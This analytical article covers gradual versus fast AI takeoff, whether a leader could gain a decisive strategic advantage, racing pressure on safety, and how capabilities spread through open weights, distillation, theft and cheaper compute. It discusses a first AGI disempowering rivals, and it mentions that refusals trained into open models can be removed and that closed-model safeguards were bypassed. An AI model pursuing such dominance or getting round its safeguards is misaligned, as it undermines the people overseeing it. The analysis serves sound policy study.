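# Proliferation and multipolar competition as dangers of gradual AI takeoff

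## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond human ability. Researchers disagree about how long it will last. A slow (or gradual) takeoff lasts years, and AI has large effects on the world before the most powerful systems exist. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and one project may pull far ahead before others react. Many people who think about the risks of AI prefer a slow takeoff because it leaves time to notice and fix problems. But rival companies, foreign states and people running downloaded models can use the same years to nearly catch up with the leader. Some writers conclude that a slow takeoff carries its own danger, because more actors can misuse powerful AI or deploy it carelessly, and the leader has little room for caution with competitors close behind.

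In this debate, the frontier is the highest level of AI capability that anyone has reached at a given time, and proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors. One direct route is through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so the developer cannot take them back. In a multipolar world, several actors hold AI of similar power. The opposite is a world with a single leader, a project or state so far ahead that no rival can soon catch up. A leader has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is large enough to let it dominate everyone else.

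### From one project to many

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the link between takeoff speed and the number of leaders its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). The book starts from a simple model of growth, which the researcher Katja Grace set out for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 6*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement, and a feedback loop begins. If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls instead, intelligence grows even faster.

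The number of leaders then depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between projects. Suppose two projects reach the starting point six months apart. If takeoff lasts a week, the first project finishes long before the second begins. If it lasts ten years, their takeoffs overlap for nine and a half years, and there may be no moment at which one is overwhelmingly ahead. Bostrom therefore expected a fast takeoff to produce one leader and a slow one to allow several, and thought the cases in between could go either way. But because he expected growth to accelerate after the crossover, he thought the leading project might well gain a decisive strategic advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast".

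Bostrom's labels for takeoff speeds differ from present usage. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace reports that he defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. Most of what people now call slow takeoff is therefore Bostrom's moderate case, in which he left the number of leaders open. His work doesn't support the claim that a takeoff of three or four years must end with many leaders.

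Some of Bostrom's first readers doubted that one project could outgrow the world. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Grace pointed out that before the crossover most of a project's improvement comes from outside it, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend), considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If the team became 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even at 10,000 times it would account for only a modest fraction of world output. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability would bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but he thought such a change less likely than Bostrom did.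 Without one, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

In 2018 Christiano published a fuller case for gradual change in the essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated online. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would bring almost as much economic growth and almost as great military capabilities. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that weaker systems had already transformed. To make the prediction testable, Christiano defined slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At the present pace a doubling takes about 25 years, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra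 Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff is very fast by ordinary standards. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The part of the 2018 essay most relevant to the number of leaders is a short passage on why the disagreement matters, quoted in Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of working notes on the debate. According to the passage, whoever first develops artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work) in a fast takeoff has a massive advantage over everyone else and great freedom in using it. In a slow takeoff, other actors already have "nearly-as-good-AGI", so a group that restricts its own system cannot take any action that settles the outcome. Alexander concludes that a slow takeoff offers many chances to influence events but "no real locus of control", because competition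 among many firms and governments decides most of what happens.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for a fast takeoff since at least 2008, rejects the inference that similar technology will have similar impact. He points out that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that people have but far less than a tenth of the effect on the planet. He makes the same point about business. If near-identical ideas brought comparable results, some forerunner of Amazon with almost all of Jeff Bezos's plan should today be worth a tenth as much as Amazon, and Yudkowsky knows of none. If he is right, a follower could have almost everything the leader has, still lack the crucial piece, and gain very little from being close behind. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, whereas developers work directly on making AI useful and so have less reason to leave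 large gains unexploited. That seems a fair reply to the analogy, but it doesn't show that AI research contains no thresholds of this kind.

"Gradual" and "many projects" are separate claims, though a good deal of the literature treats them as one. The usual measures of takeoff track only pace. Christiano's counts doublings of output. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to AI that could automate all of them. One company could pass through every stage on either scale without a close rival. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that a gradual takeoff may still have a single winner. The Issawiki notes describe another possibility, in which progress is gradual until systems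 approach human-level generality and then jumps. Some people also still expect a single winner. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the strategy behind this belief as a race to build the first self-improving AGI, in the hope that it improves quickly enough to eclipse rivals who "might only be slightly behind".

### The argument in five premises

Set out in order, the case against slow takeoff looks like this:

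1. A slow takeoff keeps followers close to the leader.
2. When followers are close, many actors hold AI near the frontier.
3. The more actors hold such AI, the more misuse and careless deployment there will be.
4. Developers with close rivals cut back on caution.
5. A single leader far ahead of everyone else would have had slack, meaning time and resources to spend on caution without losing its lead.

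The conclusion is that a slow takeoff brings dangers that a fast takeoff with one leader would avoid. A fast takeoff has its own dangers, so this does not mean a slow one is worse overall.

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical. They concern how quickly followers catch up, how many followers there are, and what people do with AI when more of them have it. Benchmarks, release dates and records of misuse provide direct evidence about these premises, although the third also requires a guess about capabilities that nobody has yet had the chance to abuse. Premises 4 and 5 are strategic. They concern what a developer will choose, given what it expects its rivals to do. The support for them comes partly from game theory, such as the racing model of Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, and partly from the conduct of companies and states under pressure. The premise about the single leader is also counterfactual.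 Such a leader would have an opportunity to be careful, but might not take it.

The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from close followers to many holders. If the cost of entry is high enough, three companies can stay close to each other for years while nobody else comes near them, so the argument needs a reason for that cost to fall. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considers one way it could. If every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and one should expect more actors near the state of the art.

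Misuse by outsiders becomes much more likely when a great many people have access to advanced AI, whereas a single close rival is enough to pressure a developer to be less cautious. Showing that very few organisations will reach the frontier would therefore answer most of the worry about misuse, but not the worry about racing.

Bostrom illustrates how a race puts pressure on safety work. Suppose the last part of the control mechanism, which keeps an AI doing what its designers intend, takes six months to design and test, and nobody can begin it until the rest of the system is finished. In a tight race, a team that stops to do this work may lose the lead to a less careful one. A large pool of competitors probably includes at least one team willing to go ahead without safeguards, and it also makes it harder for teams to agree on restraint. Or suppose a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than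 an unsafe one. A frontrunner with a sizeable lead could accept that handicap for a while, but a team with a close competitor might lose its place. Bostrom is writing about openness rather than takeoff speed, but his reasoning carries over as long as a slow takeoff also narrows the distance between projects, which premise 1 asserts.

People who favour a slow takeoff mostly grant that it spreads AI more widely. The plainest admission is in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post by two outsiders who tried to state OpenAI's strategy as persuasively as they could without fully believing it. They started from a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that many at the company thought the safest combination was AGI arriving soon and a slow takeoff. In their version of the argument, a slow and continuous takeoff lets regulators respond and lets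 researchers use each generation of systems to help make the next one safe. But they concede that it "likely means more actors are involved and greater proliferation of powerful models" than if one lab jumped far ahead.

They call this drawback "partially mitigated" if AGI comes soon, because the leaders would then still be the current top companies, mostly in the West, which might find it easier to coordinate than whoever replaced them. When they wrote, they counted only a handful of frontier labs, all Western, but they listed reasons why the number might grow: stronger commercial incentives, lower barriers to entry, followers catching up, and staff leaving to found new labs. A slower takeoff gives each of these more time to operate, which weakens the mitigation.

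Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, who also prefer a slow takeoff, accept the same prediction but are less troubled by it. They expect a "highly multipolar scenario" because commercial developers would license out copies of their systems and competitors would have time to develop comparable alternatives. They see some advantages in this, since it would keep something closer to the existing balance of power in the short term and leave the world less exposed to the failure of any one system. They do not claim to know whether multipolar outcomes are good overall. They disagree with the proliferation argument about how much harm the additional holders would do.

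### Misuse, accidents and conflict

That harm could take several forms, which writers often fail to distinguish. They are easy to confuse because different people, acting for different reasons, can cause the same outcome, as one of Bostrom's examples shows. He imagines biotechnology that lets anyone with modest means engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, while protection against it remains prohibitively expensive. This is an extreme case of an offence-defence balance (whether a technology makes attack or protection easier, given equal effort on both sides) that favours attack. In a world where many actors can act independently, Bostrom expects someone to release the organism eventually, whether by accident, for blackmail, to bring on the apocalypse, or in war. The chance of avoiding this falls as more actors gain access to the technology.

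Misuse by outsiders is deliberate harm by people who did not build the system. Examples include the blackmailer, the would-be destroyer of the world, and an ordinary criminal with an open-weight model. The risk depends mostly on how many people can get the capability, because when access is wide enough, even a tiny fraction with bad intentions amounts to a significant number of attackers.

A careless developer can cause an accident without meaning any harm, by releasing a system it has not tested properly or losing control of one it believed was safe. More developers mean more chances for a serious mistake, and pressure adds to the risk because hurried teams test less. Accidents are therefore the one danger that both the spread of AI and the closeness of rivals directly increase. They are also the danger against which a company's good intentions offer the least reassurance.

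Conflict between rivals can happen even if only two actors have powerful AI systems. The actors are states, or companies backed by states. Because they are nearly equal, each may fear that the other is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and may act first. Keeping model weights from the public would keep powerful systems from many criminals, but it would do little to reassure two governments that already have them.

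## How takeoff speed changes the leader's advantage

According to the first premise, a slow takeoff keeps followers close to the leader. "Close" can refer to time or to ability. The calendar lead is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is how much more the leader's systems can do than the follower's at the same moment. Takeoff speed strongly affects the capability gap but does not by itself affect the calendar lead. The two are easy to confuse, and this confusion occurs in at least one well-known argument about slow takeoff.

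### Months and multiples

Suppose that capability doubles at a fixed interval and that the follower repeats the leader's progress some months later. A simple formula then links the two measures:

capability gap = 2^(calendar lead / doubling time)

If capability doubles every year, a leader six months ahead has systems about 1.4 times (2^(6/12)) as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader's systems 64 times (2^6) as capable. The table gives the factor for other leads and speeds.

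| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

Some researchers take the lower rows seriously. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) draws on estimates that better software currently doubles the effective computing power of AI about every six months. Automating AI research might make this three to six times faster, cutting the doubling time to one or two months. A six-month lead would then give the leader 8 to 64 times as much effective computing power as its rival, instead of twice as much. Nobody knows how that advantage would translate into economic or military power.

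If the doubling time is fixed and the follower stays the same number of months behind, the leader stays ahead by the same factor. That factor grows if the doubling time shortens during the takeoff. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models an 18-month takeoff in which better AI speeds up the research on its successors. The leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of Gan's capability scale and only 3 to cover the second half. A follower on the same path three months behind would be halfway up the scale when the leader reached the top.

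Bostrom's comparison between the length of a takeoff and the gap between two projects also works with more followers. If four followers are 4, 7, 12 and 18 months behind the leader, a 3-month takeoff ends before any of them reaches the level at which the leader's takeoff began, and a 24-month takeoff ends after all four have reached it. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo later worked on, puts the leading company's rivals 3 to 9 months behind.

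Followers are no closer to the leader in time in a slow takeoff, although the field looks more crowded. If each follower needs as long as the leader to complete its takeoff, the nearest one finishes at month 7 in the fast case and month 28 in the slow case, four months after the leader in both. But when the leader finishes, the nearest follower has not begun its takeoff in the fast case, while in the slow case it is 20 months into a 24-month takeoff.

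Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, reach a similar result with a model of conflict between AGIs. They ask whether the first AGI can permanently disempower the second before the second can defend itself. It can if:

takeoff time + attack time < lag + takeoff time + defence time

Takeoff time appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. The outcome then depends on whether preparing an attack takes less time than the lag and the preparation of a defence combined. A single winner is almost certain if the average lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days to prepare and a defence takes 3, but very unlikely if the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30.

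The cancellation depends on the assumptions that both AGIs take equally long to complete their takeoffs and that neither can mount a defence until it has finished. The second assumption is hard to accept for a slow takeoff, because a follower 20 months into a 24-month takeoff would already have strong systems that its developers could use to prepare. Takeoff speed may therefore still affect the number of survivors by changing the capability gap between leader and follower.

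### Kokotajlo's case for a single winner

In his 2019 post, Kokotajlo accepted for the sake of argument that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects contributing to progress. He still thought there was a 30% or greater chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Kokotajlo drew on military history and compared states using Elo ratings from chess, where a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He estimated that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state was at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would have outmatched the entire world of 1910. Kokotajlo said he was not a historian, and the comparison is generous to the later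 army, which would soon need fuel and spare parts that the older world could not supply.

But if a 30-year lead really was enough, then a three-year lead would be enough if everything happened 10 times faster, because three years would contain as much progress as 30 did before. If everything happened 100 times faster, 0.3 years, or less than four months, would be enough. Kokotajlo thought leads of 0.3 to 3 years were reasonably common in technology.

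Kokotajlo used a toy model to argue that a project could get that far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project makes discoveries at its own rate and chooses whether to publish or hoard them. It can use everything public plus its own hoard. Suppose the public pool holds 1,000 discoveries, the leader has hoarded 50, and each of 20 rivals has hoarded 30. The rivals have 600 private discoveries between them, but each can use only 1,030, while the leader can use 1,050. If the leader also adds to its hoard a little faster than any single rival, its advantage grows.

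The model works only if the leader can keep its secrets. Competitors can learn of its discoveries through leaks, spies and products they can copy. Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks and spying to become 10 or 100 times faster, because the same kinds of people would still be working in the same kinds of institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo thought one AI project would leak far less than an entire economy such as England's, which failed to keep its early industrial technology at home. He also thought a project could go years without selling its discoveries, since investors and parent companies were already covering AI labs' losses. Rivals might pool their research against the leader, but he expected this to be harder to organize than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends heavily on a few talented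 people talking face to face.

In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing, and the front-runner's lead shrinks from a year to six months as progress speeds up. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, but at the speeds he assumed, the figure should be 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach the 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, which is in the upper part of his range.

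### The retraction

A few months later Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake, which was that he had confused leads in ideas with leads in time. He explains this in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). Many readers had attacked the claim that a leader could keep its lead for several years, but as far as he could tell none had noticed this error.

In Kokotajlo's revised model, a project makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. If every project hoards its ideas, the leader starts with more and therefore finds new ones faster, so its lead in ideas grows, but its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a highway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

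Real projects don't keep all their discoveries to themselves. Suppose the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research. In Kokotajlo's analogy, this is like a strong wind that supplies 90% of the front car's acceleration and pushes the other car just as hard. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

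In a hypothetical example, the leader has 36 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains one idea a month, so the leader is three years ahead. If public research speeds up until the follower gains ten ideas a month, the same 36 ideas give a lead of less than four months, and the leader would need 360 to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small fraction of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff is almost as hard as it would have been to stretch a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

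One reader asked whether the ability to dominate others might depend on a lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo accepted that it might, and called his own model "a bit janky". But the original argument fails even if the lead is measured in ideas. If domination used to require a 30-year lead at one idea a month, it required a lead of 360 ideas. The leader in the example is still only about 36 ahead, because progress that everyone shares doesn't add to the lead.

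Kokotajlo told another reader that a slow takeoff could still produce a single winner, but that he now saw a strong automatic force against this whenever many projects share in the progress. He thought a decisive strategic advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as the technology. He was unsure whether this difference would offset the shrinking lead.

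### How long a leader can stop

The simple argument for premise 1 leaves out this difference between time and capability. A slow takeoff narrows the capability gap because less happens in each month of the lead, but it does not by itself shorten the lead. A follower that is six months behind and repeats the leader's progress exactly will still be six months behind after a ten-year takeoff. Kokotajlo's wind does shorten the lead, but by speeding up public progress, which could also happen in a fast takeoff. The better, indirect argument for premise 1 is that a slow takeoff gives departing staff, publications, spies and copied products more time to carry the leader's discoveries to its rivals.

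For a leader that wants to pause for safety work, the months matter more than the multiple. Even so, a project that is six months ahead can't necessarily stop for six months. Gan distinguishes the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could halt and remain ahead. The two are equal if the follower simply repeats the leader's progress. They come apart in Gan's model, where the follower also learns from the leader:

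follower's speed = its own research + δ × capability gap

When the leader halts, the gap shrinks, so the follower has less left to learn from the leader and relies increasingly on its own research. If that research goes at a constant speed, the follower catches up in ln(1 + u)/δ months, where δ is the share of the gap that knowledge from the leader closes each month, and u is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own when the leader halts. In Gan's main example, which also lets research accelerate, the follower is six months behind, initially borrows 81% of its progress, and needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. A follower with the same lag but as much computing power as the leader, and no borrowed progress, needs 4.4 months.

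The time available can also shrink while the capability gap stays the same. Suppose both sides agree to stop developing more capable AI but continue to add chips. If the follower in the main example breaks the agreement at once, it needs 12 months to catch up. It needs 8.6 months if it waits a year and 5.7 months if it waits two, because it has more computing power by then. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a published scenario and chose most of the other inputs for illustration, so the numbers don't describe any real pair of countries.

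### What could still open a large gap

A slow takeoff can lengthen the lead if the leader is consistently faster than its rivals. If two projects start level and one advances twice as fast as the other, then after two years the slower project will need another two years to reach the point where the faster one is now. In a three-month takeoff, the same difference in speed would leave it only three months behind.

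A leading company can keep progressing faster than its competitors by hoarding its discoveries. Kokotajlo's review lists other ways to stay faster: big companies lobby for rules that keep competitors out, a known leader attracts talent and investment, and a product with more users may bring in more data. But a company that refuses to sell its innovations gives up income, and competitors that sell theirs may outgrow it. It can keep some of that income by selling access to its systems while keeping its methods secret.

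A leader that does a large share of all research depends less on the public supply of ideas. Kokotajlo thought that if a single corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage. The most direct way to reach such a position is to control a large share of the world's computing power, though the returns diminish. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, so a project needs four times as much computing power to go twice as fast. States can command resources on this scale more easily than companies. Christiano doubted that a company could pull far enough ahead but agreed that a major power might.

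The leader's income could also pay for a growing share of the hardware. Sytsma simulated two competing economies over 20 years, assuming that better AI leads to wider use, wider use improves the AI, and the extra income buys more chips. Across 4,000 runs with different assumptions, the follower caught up in about a fifth. In about half, the leader's income grew to more than 100 times the follower's. Lengthening the initial head start from 3 to 24 months hardly changed how often the follower caught up, but it made the hundredfold gap more common.

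Of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 96% included a feedback in which a lead in technology directly increases its own growth, as it would if AI improved AI. Nearly all the others depended on reinvesting income in hardware. The simulation is better evidence about which feedback matters most than about how likely a runaway leader is, because Sytsma drew the strength of the technology feedback uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. About five in eight runs therefore assumed from the outset that a technology gap tends to widen by itself.

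A leader's advantage in hardware and customers may also last longer than its lead in models. Sytsma illustrates this with the Chinese company DeepSeek in a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. More efficient methods can bring a follower's models close to the leader's, but they don't give the follower the leader's data centres or put the follower's AI to use across an economy.

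Sytsma's results suggest that the most powerful source of a large gap would be AI that speeds up its own maker's research. AI systems already help write the code for new ones and run experiments to improve them, according to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that once the pace of progress depends only on how good the AI systems are at research, any gap can only grow, and even a small lead becomes insurmountable.

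Kokotajlo's example of the cars shows why a growing gap need not be insurmountable. Suppose a leader six months ahead builds AI that makes its research four times as fast. By the time the follower builds the same AI, the leader has made progress that would once have taken 24 months, so the gap is four times as large. But if the follower's research then becomes four times as fast too, the follower covers that ground in six months. The follower can't catch up only if it never gets the same speed-up, or if the leader can use its six months to stop it.

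*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that a leader could get far enough ahead to overwhelm its rivals. AI that would overwhelm a rival limited to today's systems may not overwhelm one whose systems are only slightly behind the leader's. A well-resourced rival might also steal the leader's model weights and catch up immediately, if it has the skill to use and improve the stolen model.

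A large gap could also open without outsiders noticing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that AI could accelerate research inside a laboratory before it has much effect on the economy. The takeoff would still look slow to the public, and perhaps to governments. Competitors would have no product to copy and might not know there was anything to steal.

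## How advanced capabilities spread, and what slows them

Advanced AI will spread from a leader and its close followers to many holders only if it gets cheaper to reach a given level of capability. Training costs may fall for everyone, or a follower may obtain a finished model, or some of the knowledge behind it, without repeating the leader's work.

### Falling training costs

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a system that could correctly classify 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to cheaper computation and better algorithms, which they combine in one expression:

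performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into computation and f_a converts computation into performance. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

Suppose a model can find serious flaws in software once its performance passes some threshold. The biggest developer reaches it first, a mid-sized company later, and eventually a hobbyist. But the improvements that let the hobbyist reach the threshold will also have taken the biggest developer well past it. A capability can therefore reach thousands of people while the leader keeps its advantage, and misuse by outsiders could grow without competition among the leading developers becoming any closer. The preparation window is the time between a capability's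 first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

Smaller developers catch up on tasks with a performance ceiling, such as recognising handwritten digits, because the leader has little left to gain. On other tasks, Pilz and colleagues expected the gap to widen, since the largest developers were raising their spending fastest. They also warned that some dangerous tools may never need a large budget. An early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3.

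A later paper, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), supports the distinction between the two effects. It compared the scores of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on a broad exam with the computation used to train them. At the frontier, computation explained 80–90% of performance. The best model at the end of the period used about 5,000 times as much computation as the best one at the start, while algorithmic progress shared across the field contributed a factor of only 7.5. Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier, where the computation major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. Developers were at the frontier largely because they had access to chips, while know-how determined how much computation others needed to repeat what the frontier had already done.

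Estimates of how fast these costs fall differ widely. An older estimate, based on data from 2012 to 2023, is that the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of three each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the factor at 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025 and forecasts 20 for the following year, with a range from 2 to 200. At constant hardware prices, a $100 million training run would cost $1 million after about four years at the older rate, 20 months at 16 times a year, and just over a year at 60.

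The figures differ partly because the older one covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, while MIRI's also covers the refinement that follows. A follower may also have trained on a stronger model's answers, and its own total doesn't include the computation this saves.

Small developers may not get the full benefit of better algorithms. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), many improvements help mainly in very large training runs. Frontier developers became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller developers' gains were much closer to those from better hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that this may be because researchers had more computation every year and looked for methods that could use it. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might instead find methods that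 suit small runs.

Whether a developer with a small budget ever catches up also depends on how performance is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one whose budget never changes. If the measure of performance has an upper limit, the difference eventually shrinks to nothing. If it has no limit, the difference persists unless performance rises extremely slowly with computation (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation).

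For example, suppose an expensive model gets 99.5% of steps right and a cheap one gets 99%. On a job of 100 steps where any mistake means failure, the expensive model succeeds 61% of the time and the cheap one 37%, even though they score almost the same on a test of single steps. People with small budgets would therefore become able to commit crimes that take a fixed level of skill, but they could still be at a disadvantage in a contest against opponents who can afford better AI.

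### Open weights

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the trained system without paying for its training, but still has to pay to run it. The Chinese company Z.ai plans about 3 trillion parameters for its next large model, GLM-5.5. At one byte each, these would fill about 3 terabytes of memory, which is far more than a home computer has, but a few rented servers could hold them. Serving millions of customers takes far more hardware, so a shortage of computing power can limit a company without stopping a criminal who needs only a few copies. UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, a Mexican university's summary of press reports, mentions that Z.ai's rival Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked computing power.

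Nobody can undo an open release. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, close accounts, fix weaknesses or withdraw the model. If it releases the model openly, it has no such control over the copies people download, and they can make more. A later ban might deter law-abiding firms, but existing copies would still work.

For much the same reason, built-in safeguards don't survive a model's release. Some, such as filters that screen questions and answers, run on the developer's servers and aren't part of the model. Others come from training the model to refuse certain requests, but those refusals depend on the parameters, which anyone who has a copy can change.

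Some open models rarely refuse harmful requests to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a test of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by the nonprofit SaferAI. The model refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or potentially harmful biology. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two other closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the companies that run those models can patch the weaknesses.

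### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes several methods. A developer can collect the stronger model's answers or step-by-step reasoning as training examples. It can also use the stronger model to clean its data or grade its own model's attempts at hard problems. The developer gets selected skills rather than the whole system. Distillation doesn't require stealing the stronger model's weights, so securing them doesn't prevent it.

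A project to train one model on another's answers can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 experiment at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model.

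Commercial campaigns to copy models are much larger. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to an estimate that CNAS cites, these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. By comparison, the worked examples that DeepSeek used for its R1 model contained an estimated 6.4 billion tokens. Copying can also begin almost as soon as a model is released. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

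It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Settling this would require training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, which CNAS estimates would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

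Test scores don't show how much distillation helps either. Chinese models do better at coding than at abstract puzzles, but this could be because coding skills are easier to distil or because Chinese firms invest in the more profitable skills. CNAS argues that firms in such a competitive market would not spend so much on distillation if it didn't work. That is a good reason to think it helps, but it doesn't show by how much.

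### Theft, staff and rediscovery

Stealing a model's weights would give the thief the same finished model as an open release, but nobody else would get it. A stolen method could be more useful in the long run, because it can help build new models after the current one is out of date. Pilz and colleagues expected competitors, states and perhaps major terrorist groups to attempt such thefts. Much less public evidence exists about theft than about distillation, perhaps because a successful thief has no reason to reveal it and the victim may not notice.

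Anyone could once learn many of the leading developer's methods from published research. But while OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, it disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that by then improvements in efficiency spread mainly through employees who changed companies. The new employer gets someone who knows which approaches work and, just as usefully, which ones failed, but it still has to pay for the computation.

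A follower can also work out the same ideas for itself. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models, including a phone maker and the food-delivery firm Meituan. Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips. This suggests that the necessary skills have spread widely, but it isn't clear evidence of independent discovery. According to the Reuters investigation, researchers from Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University had described, four months before the release, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce training material for a smaller model.

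### Chip controls

If computing power determines who is at the frontier, restricting chips should hold back the strongest followers more than people who repeat old results at low cost. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. According to the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to these chips their major constraint. The controls can affect people who download an already trained model only by delaying when that model becomes available.

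Restricted Nvidia chips have reached China despite the controls. Chinese companies and the Chinese military have $10 billion worth of them, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), an opinion article. Chinese developers could also rent the chips in other countries without importing them. Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to a report cited in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026).

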